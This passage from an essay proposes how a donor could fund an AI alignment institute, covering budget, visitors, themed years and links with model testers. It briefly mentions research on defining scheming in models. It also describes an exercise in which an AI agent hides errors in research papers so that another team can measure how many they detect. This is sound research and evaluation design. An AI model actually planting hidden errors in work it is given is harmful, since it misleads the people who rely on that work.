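With $160 million, the donor could endow $40 million, which would provide $1.8 million a year at the same draw rate, and spend the other $120 million evenly over ten years.

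| Part | Yearly cost | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent posts, from the endowment | $1.8 million | 6 people at $300,000 |
| Five-year posts | $6 million | 20 people at $300,000 |
| Visitors | $3.6 million | 30 people at $120,000 |
| Computing and tests on real models | $2.4 million | Shared by everyone |

This would support 56 people at a time for ten years, and six people at a time after that. The figures are illustrative, and computing would probably need a larger share if the researchers relied heavily on models. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety projects, is one place to propose something like it.

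Visitors would matter more at an alignment institute than they did in mathematics, because they would bring news from AI companies and from fields the permanent staff had not thought of. Some of them should be young. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need much mentoring, and its founders worry about the effect on that generation. They also say that research judgment comes from long experience and close supervision. If models take over the routine work that beginners used to learn from, someone will have to teach that judgment deliberately. Iliad and MATS could send their best fellows to such an institute for a year or two.

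Themed years would suit some of the problems. A group of logicians, economists and people who train neural networks could spend a year in the same building, looking for a definition of scheming that researchers can test on a real model. They would need to set themselves a deadline and a joint product, as the univalent foundations group did. But a theme can be a poor way to choose people, because an institute that invited only experts on its current subject would soon have nobody to point out that the subject was a dead end.

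The theorists need regular contact with people who train or test AI systems, and occasional seminars would probably not be enough. When Lee and Yang were working on parity, Lee could walk upstairs and ask Wu, an experimentalist. An alignment institute could employ a few engineers to try out its theorists' definitions on models, and exchange staff with a testing body such as UK AISI. It should avoid depending on one company for access to models, because the company could withdraw it after a critical paper. Models whose weights anyone can download reduce this dependence, even if they are some months behind the best ones.

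Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that such an institute could run every year. One team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. The organizers know where the errors are, so they can measure how many the second team misses. A theorist who missed half of them would have good reason to ask for help, and the institute would learn whose judgment to trust without waiting thirty years.
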